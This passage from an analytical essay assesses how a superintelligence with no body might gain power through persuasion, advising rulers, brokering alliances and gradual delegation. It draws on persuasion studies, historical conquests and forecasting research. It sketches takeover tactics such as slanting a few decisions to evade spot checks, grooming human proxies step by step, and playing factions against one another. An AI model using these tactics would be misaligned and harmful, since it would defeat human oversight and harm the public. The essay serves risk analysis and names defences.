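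Training for persuasion seems to help more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The researchers also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, by having a second program pick the most promising of at least twelve draft replies. That makes persuasive AI widely available, which is bad for the public but also for a system that hopes to be the only great persuader in the world.

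### From an opinion to a sacrifice

A shift of 13 points out of 100 is large by the standards of political advertising. It might move someone's view of a proposed British policy from 45 to 58, or from mild opposition to mild support. But the person has given up nothing, and most of the change soon disappears. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments with debaters, only about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Nobody has tested whether regular conversations would sustain the effect.

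AI can also get people to act, at least when acting is easy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who talked to a model for about seven minutes about a real petition. To sign it, they had to go to another website and give their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

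However, the versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue changed the most minds but was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while most signatures came from people who already had. So a system trying to get people to act might do better to look for sympathisers than to argue with opponents. Political parties do roughly the same to get out the vote, but this approach limits the system to causes that enough people already favour.

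Signing a petition takes a few minutes, and the money in the donation experiment was a £1 bonus that the researchers had just given participants. A soldier who joins a coup risks prison or death, and an accountant who hides a payment may lose her career. No experiment on AI persuasion has asked people to take risks like these, and ethics committees would not allow it. The measured effects can't simply be scaled up, because a conversation that gets an extra 20 people in a hundred to sign a petition might get none of them to break the law.

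Older evidence suggests that people are much less likely to obey orders given from a distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the experimenter stayed in the room, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest voltage. When he left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did, and some lied to him about the shocks they were giving. A fifth is still alarming, but these volunteers had met the experimenter and were sitting in his laboratory. A superintelligence with no body could not meet people in person, so it would presumably have less authority over them.

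A system wouldn't have to persuade everyone to take over, though. Suppose it talked to 100 million people and one in 100,000 would commit a serious crime for it. It would have 1,000 devoted proxies, perhaps enough to do a lot of damage. But if one person in 10,000 reported the conversation, the police and newspapers would receive 10,000 reports. Both rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

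The system could improve its odds by starting with innocent favours and asking for more only from people who kept agreeing, as cults and spy agencies do. Most people would then never hear anything worth reporting. This would be slower, and the system would have to judge correctly, from text alone, when each person was ready for the first request that could send them to prison. Anyone who refused at that point would also know a great deal that they could report.

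### Outside the laboratory

The best evidence that people can become loyal to an AI comes from users of GPT-4o. The model was notably warm and flattering. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o did not ask its users to campaign for it. They had talked to it for months, knew it was a machine, and campaigned because they liked it. The quiz takers who lost faith in Claude had no such history with it and were arguing about trivia, so the two cases don't really conflict. The campaign matters for a takeover story because a system has to survive its owner's wish to switch it off, and here a company gave way to its customers. But the protesters risked very little by posting complaints or cancelling subscriptions,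 and OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT anyway in February 2026, once far fewer people were using it.

Attempts to influence strangers with AI seem to have done less well. In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts used by covert influence operations, including Russian and Iranian ones. The operators had used its models to translate articles, write comments in several languages and produce articles for fake news sites. OpenAI found little sign that many real people had paid attention.

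A superintelligence could presumably write better articles and comments, but it would still need people to see them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Participants in their study spent a median of 14 minutes talking with the AI because the researchers paid them to take part.

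## Political power through advice, alliances and delegation

When a head of government signs an order, officials who have never met him carry it out, so he doesn't have to win over millions of people each time he wants something done. A superintelligence that could get such orders signed would need far fewer devoted followers than a prophet, and most of the people doing its work would think they were just doing their jobs.

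### Why anyone obeys a ruler

The objection that a program has no hands seems to assume that rulers hold power through their own strength. In the early 1550s, a French law student named La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why whole nations put up with a tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him". He thought palace guards were mostly for show, and that the guards' archers had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved. In his account, a tyrant depends on five or six people he listens to. Six hundred people profit under those six, and they in turn promote six thousand, who govern the provinces and handle the money. Eventually millions of people have some reason to keep the arrangement going.

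Two centuries later Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a sultan of Egypt, who could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, had to lead his soldiers by their opinion. People obey partly because they think the government is useful and partly because they think it has a right to rule. Hume considered fear secondary. Nobody would fear a tyrant who ruled by fear alone, because one man's strength doesn't reach far, and the rest of his power depends on people's own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others".

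Power can appear or vanish overnight because it depends on whether people expect others to obey. Suppose a thousand officers will each obey a new president if they expect at least 600 of the others to obey, and refuse otherwise. If they all expect 700 to obey, everyone does, but if they all expect 500, nobody does, even though the president is the same in both cases.

In February 1981, a Spanish colonel and about 200 armed civil guards seized the parliament, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos spent the night telephoning regional commanders, then appeared on television in uniform to say he would defend the constitution. The coup collapsed the next day. The king had defeated armed men by sending information, which is the only thing a purely intellectual system can do.

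A stranger reading out the same words would have achieved nothing. The commanders accepted the king's right to command them, knew his face and voice, and could guess that the other commanders were watching the same broadcast. A superintelligence would start without these advantages, and intelligence alone wouldn't provide them. Hume thought that even a wise and virtuous person had little influence outside a narrow circle without already having a "public character", meaning a recognised public position. The system might imitate a ruler's voice, but some of the Spanish plotters had also claimed to be acting for the king, and that stopped working once the king himself began making telephone calls.

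The system would therefore probably have to borrow authority from people who already had it.

### The adviser

The adviser proposed to MIRI in 2014 would serve anyone who asked, but an adviser to one ruler could gain power more directly. A finance minister might begin by asking it questions whose answers he can check, such as next month's tax receipts. The system does better than his staff, so he checks less often and asks harder questions. His best economists leave because nobody reads their papers, and he doesn't replace them. After a few years the system drafts the minister's options, summarises the objections to them and assesses the candidates for senior posts. He can still reject its advice, but he no longer has anyone who can tell him when he should.

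Some leaders have taken the first step by asking AI for advice. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He presumably still formed his own opinions, so this is far from dependence, but it shows that nobody would have to trick a head of government into consulting an AI.

Human advisers have often come close to ruling. La Boétie says the tyrant's inner circle manages him so well that he gets the blame for their misdeeds as well as his own. But La Boétie also lists many favourites whom their rulers destroyed, among them the philosopher Seneca, who had taught the young Nero and helped to run his empire.

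The fall of Sejanus shows the difficulty even more clearly, because his authority came from the emperor, who could take it back. Tiberius spent his last years governing Rome by letter from Capri, while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what Tiberius heard. In AD 31 Sejanus went to the Senate expecting a new honour. Instead, a consul read out a letter from Tiberius denouncing him, and he was executed that day. Sejanus had troops in the city, which an AI adviser would not, but Tiberius had secretly given command of them to someone else.

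Dismissing an AI adviser would be even easier, at least on paper, because the minister could cancel a contract. But he would have no reason to. Tiberius became suspicious because Sejanus was visibly collecting offices and allies, whereas a careful system could ask for nothing and make only small changes to its advice.

A minister could try to catch slanted advice by checking decisions at random. Suppose the system advises on 2,000 decisions a year and slants 20 of them to suit itself, and the minister has a tenth of the 2,000 properly examined. The chance that the examiners miss all 20 is only about 12 per cent. But this assumes that they can recognise slanted advice, and by this stage the people most likely to do so have left. The minister could still compare forecasts of things like tax receipts with the results. Foreign policy is much harder to check, because its results may take a decade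 to appear and nobody can see what the other choice would have led to.

The best defence is probably still a second AI, provided that it doesn't share the first one's aims.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a related danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which humans use AI to stage a coup (see also Filan, 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). The paper's central point fits La Boétie's account closely. Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could remove that need. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to himself into systems that the army later buys. A small group could also keep exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion and hacking.

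The paper is not direct evidence that a system could take power for itself, because a president or chief executive starts with an office, a budget and people who already take his orders. A system that commanded automated soldiers would also break the rules of the restricted scenario. Exclusive access to better planning is the only one of these dangers that requires only information.

Such a coup might still leave the system in a better position than the usurper. A president who dismisses everyone who might disobey him also removes the people who could check his AI or act against it. If the AI had aims of its own, he would depend on it to stay in power and have no one to help him resist it.

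Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend testing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several bodies access to the most capable ones, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. These measures would also make it harder for the finance minister's adviser to slant its advice unnoticed, since three advisers would all have to slant theirs in the same direction.

### The broker

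A system that could not win a strong government's trust might try a weak one, or a party that expects to lose, because weak factions have more reason to accept help from a stranger. The system would look for a group with a grievance and some claim to rule, give it better plans, and introduce it to others with the same enemy. Each victory would make the alliance more attractive to the next group. Eventually the system would be the only member that all the others dealt with, and it could threaten to turn the rest of the alliance against any one of them.

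The best-known argument for this route is Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). It responds to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over, using the examples of three early sixteenth-century commanders who had far less power than that.

| Commander | His own force | Opponents | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
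| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, from 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | An empire of several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | An empire much bigger than the Aztec one | Some Inca generals and a puppet emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506 to 1513 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Wealthy trading states, some with more cannons than he had | Local enemies of the states he attacked |

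Historians' figures vary somewhat. Lakeman (2025) says in *Conquest of the Incas* that Cortés started with about 400 soldiers against an empire of about 6 million, or one Spaniard for every 15,000 inhabitants.

Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule. He got into the capital, Tenochtitlan, by asking to see the emperor, then took him hostage in his own palace and governed the city through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520, and he lost many men, but he came back the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and a huge army of allies. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled the whole region.

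Pizarro also captured an emperor and ruled through him for months. Afonso wanted only strategic ports, and by 1513 he had enough of them to control much of the Indian Ocean's trade. All three succeeded while quarrelling with their own countrymen.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region if its technology and diplomacy are better than its opponents', "but not that much better". In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The winner offers them a better rallying point than rivals do, much like Hume's presumed opinion of others. Instead of the usual picture of humans fighting robots, Kokotajlo suggests picturing humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers. In this scenario, the side with advisers wins, and the advisers end up in charge.

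Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. The objection is strongest for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during a devastating plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo pointed out to one reader that smallpox seems to have arrived in Mexico only after Cortés had reached the capital and taken the emperor hostage, and that it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo at first added that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. He may have withdrawn it too quickly, because without a civil war, fewer Inca generals would have been willing to join a foreigner who had just murdered their emperor.

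Weapons are harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Spaniards had steel, gunpowder and horses, and some people think the American empires' military technology was thousands of years behind. Kokotajlo notes that guns of the time took a couple of minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico.

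It seems very unlikely that Cortés could have conquered Mexico by letter, without soldiers, as a system with no body would have to. The Tlaxcalans, who became his most important allies, fought him first and made peace after failing to defeat him. Both captured emperors were held by armed men. A purely intellectual system would lack the military force that the Spaniards' diplomacy multiplied many times over.

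It could offer intelligence and plans instead, and a faction that won three elections or battles with its help would value these highly. This substitute would work, but more slowly, because allies can see a cavalry charge at once but cannot easily tell a brilliant plan from luck.

Kokotajlo's choice of cases may also make conquest look easier than it was. He argues that he did not pick only successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had been sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and four got back. He had much the same equipment and military culture as Cortés, but found no empire to take over and few people who wanted his help.

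It is also unclear who was using whom. One commenter on the talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were already divided and looking for allies against one another, and the Spaniards were useful to them. Kokotajlo himself estimated that Cortés's army was 98 per cent native. To the Tlaxcalans, the war could look like a successful campaign against an old enemy with some foreign help. They kept privileges under Spanish rule for a long time afterwards.

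They may have been wrong not to get rid of the Spaniards in time. The Spaniards could stay because they had ships, reinforcements and a kingdom across the ocean that no Mexican army could reach. Epidemics also kept reducing the local population. A system has no such refuge, since its computers depend on territory and electricity that other people control. A faction that had won with the system's help might well keep its plans but switch it off, or at least post the faction's own guards around the data centre.

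The British conquest of Bengal is perhaps a closer precedent, because the men nominally in charge were far away and acted by letter. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 troops against an army of perhaps 50,000. He had made a secret bargain with one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his men during the battle and afterwards became ruler of Bengal. The Company replaced him three years later, and by 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

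Here the broker did get rid of its client, but it had troops on the spot. The directors in London could not intervene in person and learned about Plassey months after it was over. Clive took £234,000 for himself, then an enormous fortune, and the directors spent much of the following decades trying to control their own employees. A superintelligence could send instructions in seconds, which would help a good deal, but it would still need someone like Clive to carry them out, and that person would command the soldiers.

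A modern Clive would also have to deal with other states. One of Kokotajlo's readers asked why we don't see such takeovers today, and suggested that powerful countries would punish the attempt. They sometimes do, as when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 and a coalition drove it out within seven months. Quiet influence over a friendly government attracts much less attention, so a sensible broker would prefer elections and appointments to war. But it would then depend on the election winners, who usually have their own plans for using their power.

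### Decisions that nobody takes back

An institution can also give away power without meaning to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society even if no AI ever plotted to take it. It argues that states mostly serve their citizens because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs people to run his police. If AI did this work, voting might continue, but governments would have much less reason to care about the result. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them.

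The economy would change in a similar way. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If companies no longer needed workers, most people would lose the wages that make businesses care what they want. A government could tax the AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

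People can gradually lose control to AI without anyone intending it. A company adopts AI because its competitors have, a ministry because it is cheaper, and a government because it fears falling behind other countries. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single event causing it.

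The process might begin in a benefits office where an AI recommends decisions and an official approves each one. The recommendations are nearly always right, so approval becomes a formality and the office stops replacing officials who leave. Parliament then passes more complicated rules because the AI can apply them easily. Eventually, humans could not do the job even if the office rehired its former staff.

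Invented figures show how the cost of reversal grows. Suppose the office had 10,000 caseworkers who each cost $60,000 a year, and the system does their work for a tenth of the price, saving $540 million a year. If the office later wanted its caseworkers back and they needed two years of training, it would have to spend $1.2 billion on salaries before they decided any cases, and it would also lose the annual saving. A minister would need a very good reason to propose this, and the fact that officials no longer understand their own decisions might not seem urgent enough.

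After a generation, people may no longer see delegating decisions to the AI as a loss. La Boétie observed that the first people to live under a tyrant obey because they must, while those born later obey willingly. Officials who had never decided a case themselves might find the idea of humans doing so alarming.

Governments are interested in delegating more work to AI. According to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026), a paper prepared for an Irish Cabinet committee in November said that AI should improve public services and waiting times. Kulveit and colleagues expect good, ordinary reasons like these to drive delegation. The Irish paper is a proposal for reform, though, and is not evidence that ministers let AI make decisions for them.

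Albania has gone furthest in appearance, giving an AI called Diella the title of minister for public procurement in September 2025. But the decree made the prime minister responsible for creating and running Diella, so legal authority stayed with someone parliament could remove.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, an older and much less intelligent system, provides better evidence about reversal. From 2015 it automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments. It spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded money from many whose earnings had only fluctuated. The government largely defended the scheme until a court case in 2019, then agreed to refund A$721 million. Victims had been complaining for years, so a bad automated decision can last a long time. But the government reversed it under pressure from human judges, journalists and voters who could still understand what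 had gone wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out this kind of pressure. In these accounts, he argues, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies and governments that hold back will lose to those that don't, and that the winners will use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

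That reply is more convincing for some institutions than for others. A trading firm that waits for human approval may lose its business within months, and an army that waits might fear losing a war. But courts, schools and pension offices compete only weakly with those of other countries, so voters could keep people in charge of them for a long time if they were willing to pay for it.

Even complete delegation would not automatically give any one system world power. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control, which is different from a particular AI gaining it. If a hundred agencies relied on systems with different owners and aims, nobody might be in control. A superintelligence would need many of those agencies to rely on it or on copies of it. This is plausible, since governments often buy the same software as their neighbours. But many governments already depend on Microsoft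 for email and documents without being governed by it. Microsoft could cause chaos by withdrawing its products, but if it demanded a change in foreign policy, governments would immediately start looking for another supplier.

A system that made decisions would have more influence than one that stored documents. It could favour some companies over others, delay a permit or recommend one official for promotion, all without giving an order that anyone would question. It would have more difficulty with orders that went beyond its job. If the benefits office's system refused a pension, people would probably accept this as the office's decision, but if it told the police to arrest the minister, they would check with the minister first. Kulveit and colleagues see the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders as an important check on governments, and fear that automation will remove it. In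 the restricted scenario that check remains, because the rules require the police to be human.

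## How much intelligence alone can achieve, and what many copies add

All the routes so far depend on the assumption that a system that thinks better than people will get its way more often than they do, because it should earn more, choose better allies and see trouble coming earlier. Among humans, the connection between intelligence and power is fairly loose, though the assumption is easy to accept because humans rule the other animals.

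Some very clever scientists helped get the atomic bomb built but could not control how it was used. In 1939, Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Einstein to sign that helped persuade President Roosevelt to start research on the bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists working on the bomb signed a petition, written by Szilard, asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. Truman, who had no college degree and had once run a clothing shop that failed, apparently never saw the petition.

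### Doctors, mayors and chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over…* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman looked for the same pattern in Swedish data. The Swedish army used to test the intelligence of nearly all young men, so economists could compare the scores of men who later entered different occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of men scoring lower | Annual earnings, in kronor |
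|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | about 88% | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | about 84% | 530,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | about 80% | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | about 76% | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | about 73% | 679,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent for intelligence. In fact, the average chief executive of a large Swedish company is less intelligent than the average doctor but earns three times as much. Companies might do better if they hired cleverer chief executives, but Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that so many companies would overlook this while paying such high salaries.

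The figures are good evidence that intelligence is not enough, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help. A leader also needs charm, ambition and stamina, and few people have several rare qualities at once. If one person in a thousand were exceptionally intelligent and, independently, one in a thousand were exceptionally charming, Sweden would have only about ten people with both, and most of them would probably not be in politics. A superintelligence, as defined here, has social skill as well as reasoning ability, so the rarity of this combination in humans would not affect it.

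Extra intelligence still helps in some kinds of work, even among very able people. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a long American study of gifted children. Within the most able 1 per cent, the top quarter were about twice as likely as the bottom quarter to earn a patent, and about seven times as likely to get tenure at a leading university. But patents and tenure are awarded for finished work that experts can judge. Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter most in this kind of work, and they expect AI to be much better as an engineer than as a chief executive.

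They also think that most takeover stories wrongly compare the system with unaided people, when its opponents would have very good AI tools of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The AI chief executive could win only through strategies that nobody else could evaluate in advance, like a chess program that gives up its queen for reasons it cannot summarise. A board would have to approve such a strategy without understanding it. The argument assumes that the human-led firm's AI tools serve that firm's interests.

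Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today can do far more than their Stone Age ancestors with much the same brains, because they have better technology and institutions. On this view, a very intelligent system has only as much power as people give it or let it take. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out the routes in the earlier sections, which all involve getting people to hand power over.

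### Twelve bounces

Barak and Edelman explain the Swedish figures by arguing that intelligence helps less the further ahead someone has to plan. A government can't test a ten-year strategy in advance, as engineers can test a bridge design. By the time the results arrive, many other people have reacted to the strategy in ways nobody foresaw.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains this using chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small error in the measured starting position grows exponentially, so a forecast is good for a while and then suddenly worthless. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, from the same research group, AI Impacts, gives the example of a ball bouncing between the round bumpers of a pinball machine. Each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by at least five, so an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after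 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next one.

A player who starts with an error of one millimetre can no longer predict the ball's path after two bounces. Measuring ten million times more accurately lets the player predict ten more bounces.

The same arithmetic applies to any system whose errors double at a steady rate. If they double every *d* days, starting with an error *k* times smaller extends the useful forecast by *d* × log₂ *k* days. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations are useful for about ten days. The table shows how many days better measurements would add if errors doubled every day and a half.

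| Improvement in the starting measurements | Extra doublings before the forecast fails | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 days |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 15 days |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 20 days |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 25 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 40 days |

Every tenfold improvement adds the same five days, although each is presumably harder to achieve than the last. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites an estimate by Zhang and colleagues that a tenfold improvement would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days, which agrees with the second row. The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because very small errors in the atmosphere tend to grow faster than large ones.

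Vonich and Hakim took past weather and searched for the starting conditions that would have led GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to predict it best. The adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error at ten days and kept some skill for about 33 days, more than twice the usual limit. But the search used data on the later weather, which a real forecaster doesn't have. When they gave the same starting conditions to a second weather model, its errors fell by 21 per cent at most.

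In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. This improved the forecasts about as much as changing the starting conditions had. So some of the original success probably came from cancelling the model's errors rather than from a more accurate picture of the atmosphere. The work makes a hard two-week limit on forecasting look less certain, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast a month ahead.

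Nobody knows how fast forecasting errors grow in politics, which has no equations like those for the weather. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting experts' long-range political forecasts and found them no better than those of people who just read newspapers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, attributed this more to the difficulty of predicting politics than to the experts. They ask what would have happened if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. A plan that takes five years to make a trillion dollars, or a generation to make governments dependent, would have to survive many accidents of that kind.

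### Playing without predicting

Good pinball players, however, control the ball so that they don't have to predict twelve bounces. They catch it on a flipper, shoot it up a ramp that brings it back to the flipper, and keep it away from the bumpers. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by tiredness. Another lists ways to get a high score without playing well, such as paying a professional or tampering with the machine. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the same site argues more generally that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

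Sotala reached much the same conclusion from research on human experts. He agrees that no AI could plan every step of conquering the world in advance and then simply carry out the plan, as a genius in a film might. But real experts don't work that way either. An experienced firefighter recognises the kind of fire, does what usually works, and changes course when something looks wrong. An AI could do the same, but faster and while considering more possibilities.

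Cegłowski uses Australia's war on emus to argue that a cleverer side with better technology can still lose. In 1932 the army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were eating farmers' wheat, but the birds scattered and mostly escaped. The government later used a better plan, paying a bounty for each bird, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The government could try again because the emus had no way to retaliate after the first attempt.

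A superintelligence might not get a second attempt so easily, but it could keep its options open. If it needed a friendly government, it could help three parties a little instead of relying on one. This is more robust than a long plan, but it takes about three times the resources and gives three sets of politicians a chance to notice who is helping their rivals.

Fast reactions can also make up for poor predictions. One of the pinball commenters pointed out that the hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but the reactor's control system holds it in place by correcting it very quickly. A bodiless system can't correct a minister that quickly, because it has to send him a message and he may not read it for hours. Another commenter compared learning only from human writing to playing pinball by telling somebody else when to press the flipper. The comparison fits acting through proxies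 even better, because the system can't correct events faster than its proxies respond, however quickly it thinks.

Sotala's other reply is that the limits on prediction don't show how close humans are to reaching them. The size of the birth canal and the energy the brain consumes limit human intelligence, and neither has anything to do with how predictable the world is. According to research he cites, people can usually imagine only about three causes and six steps at once when predicting how events might unfold. He also cites a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs, called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. The superforecasters had no secret information and spent only a few hours a day forecasting. Most people's forecasts evidently fail because of careless thinking, long before chaos makes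 prediction impossible.

Skill also depends on practice with prompt, clear feedback. Sotala reproduces a list of occupations in which experts do well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians, and another in which they do badly, including intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and people who select staff. The first group soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts often never find out, and each case they work on differs from the last.

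A system planning a takeover could practise some of the work, such as selling software or writing persuasive letters, millions of times. But nobody has ever taken over the world, so it would have no successful example to study, and it could find out whether generals would obey it only by giving them an order.

### Level with the superforecasters

Forecasting contests test more directly whether AI can predict human affairs better than people can. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

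The main contest is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later scored 0.102, so the gap was equal to about a year of progress. The institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, give or take most of a year.

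The developers' technical report on *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system that reads news and estimates probabilities, claimed that the system could match or exceed expert humans. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The same month, Scott Alexander was slightly more cautious in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He estimated that the best AIs would score about 31 on the scale he used, against 36 for top professionals, and expected them to catch up in about six months.

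*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) soon raised a serious objection to the announcement. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price with each question, so a program that simply repeated the price would do rather well. The paper compared forecasters with the price they were given. Of the 527 that ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the chance that some would look good by luck in so many tests. That includes the superforecasters, so the two sides may have drawn level partly because neither could improve much on the market price.

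Political forecasting doesn't look like chess, where programs overtook the world champion in the 1990s and soon became much better than any human player. If most of the remaining error in political forecasts comes from chance, the best people and the best machines will end up close in accuracy, however intelligent the machines become. The market result is weak evidence for this, but AI reached this level only months ago, so it is too early to say that it has stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly held so far.

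Forecasting contests also don't test the skill a takeover would need most, which is predicting the effects of one's own actions. Contestants predict events that they normally can't influence. A system choosing between two letters to a general needs to predict how he would respond to each. He will read only one, so even afterwards the system can't be sure it chose correctly.

### Proofs and proteins

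Mathematics shows what AI can do when a job requires only thinking. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000, mostly after a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. These results are strong evidence that human mathematicians were not near the limit of what a mind could do.

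The results are less impressive where a laboratory has to confirm them. In November OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins to attach to particular targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News, citing an article in *Nature*, reported that about 11 per cent of the designs attached to their targets in the laboratory.

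The mathematical model's success rate was no higher, at about 9 per cent (372 out of 4,000). The two figures measure very different things, but they suggest that mathematics goes faster because checking an answer also takes only thinking, not because the models are right more often. To check a design, a protein designer has to make the protein and wait. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that works on such proofs.

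An 11 per cent success rate is still useful. If designs succeeded or failed independently, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. Testing causes serious delay when each step depends on the one before. Ten rounds of testing that each take three weeks add up to 30 weeks, even if the thinking between them takes no time.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which played chess against itself and within hours could beat everyone, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes kill people, so developers could collect experience only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty in gaining new knowledge about people and organisations, because societies won't let anyone run a huge number of experiments on economic policy.

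A superintelligence might avoid some experiments by reading. Sotala points out that the internet holds a vast record of people arguing, buying, flirting and falling out, which a system could use to test its theories of human behaviour without talking to anyone. This should work well for ordinary behaviour, but the record contains far less about how officers react when a machine asks them to change sides. The system would also have difficulty testing this by asking some officers beforehand.

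### Three hundred million remote workers

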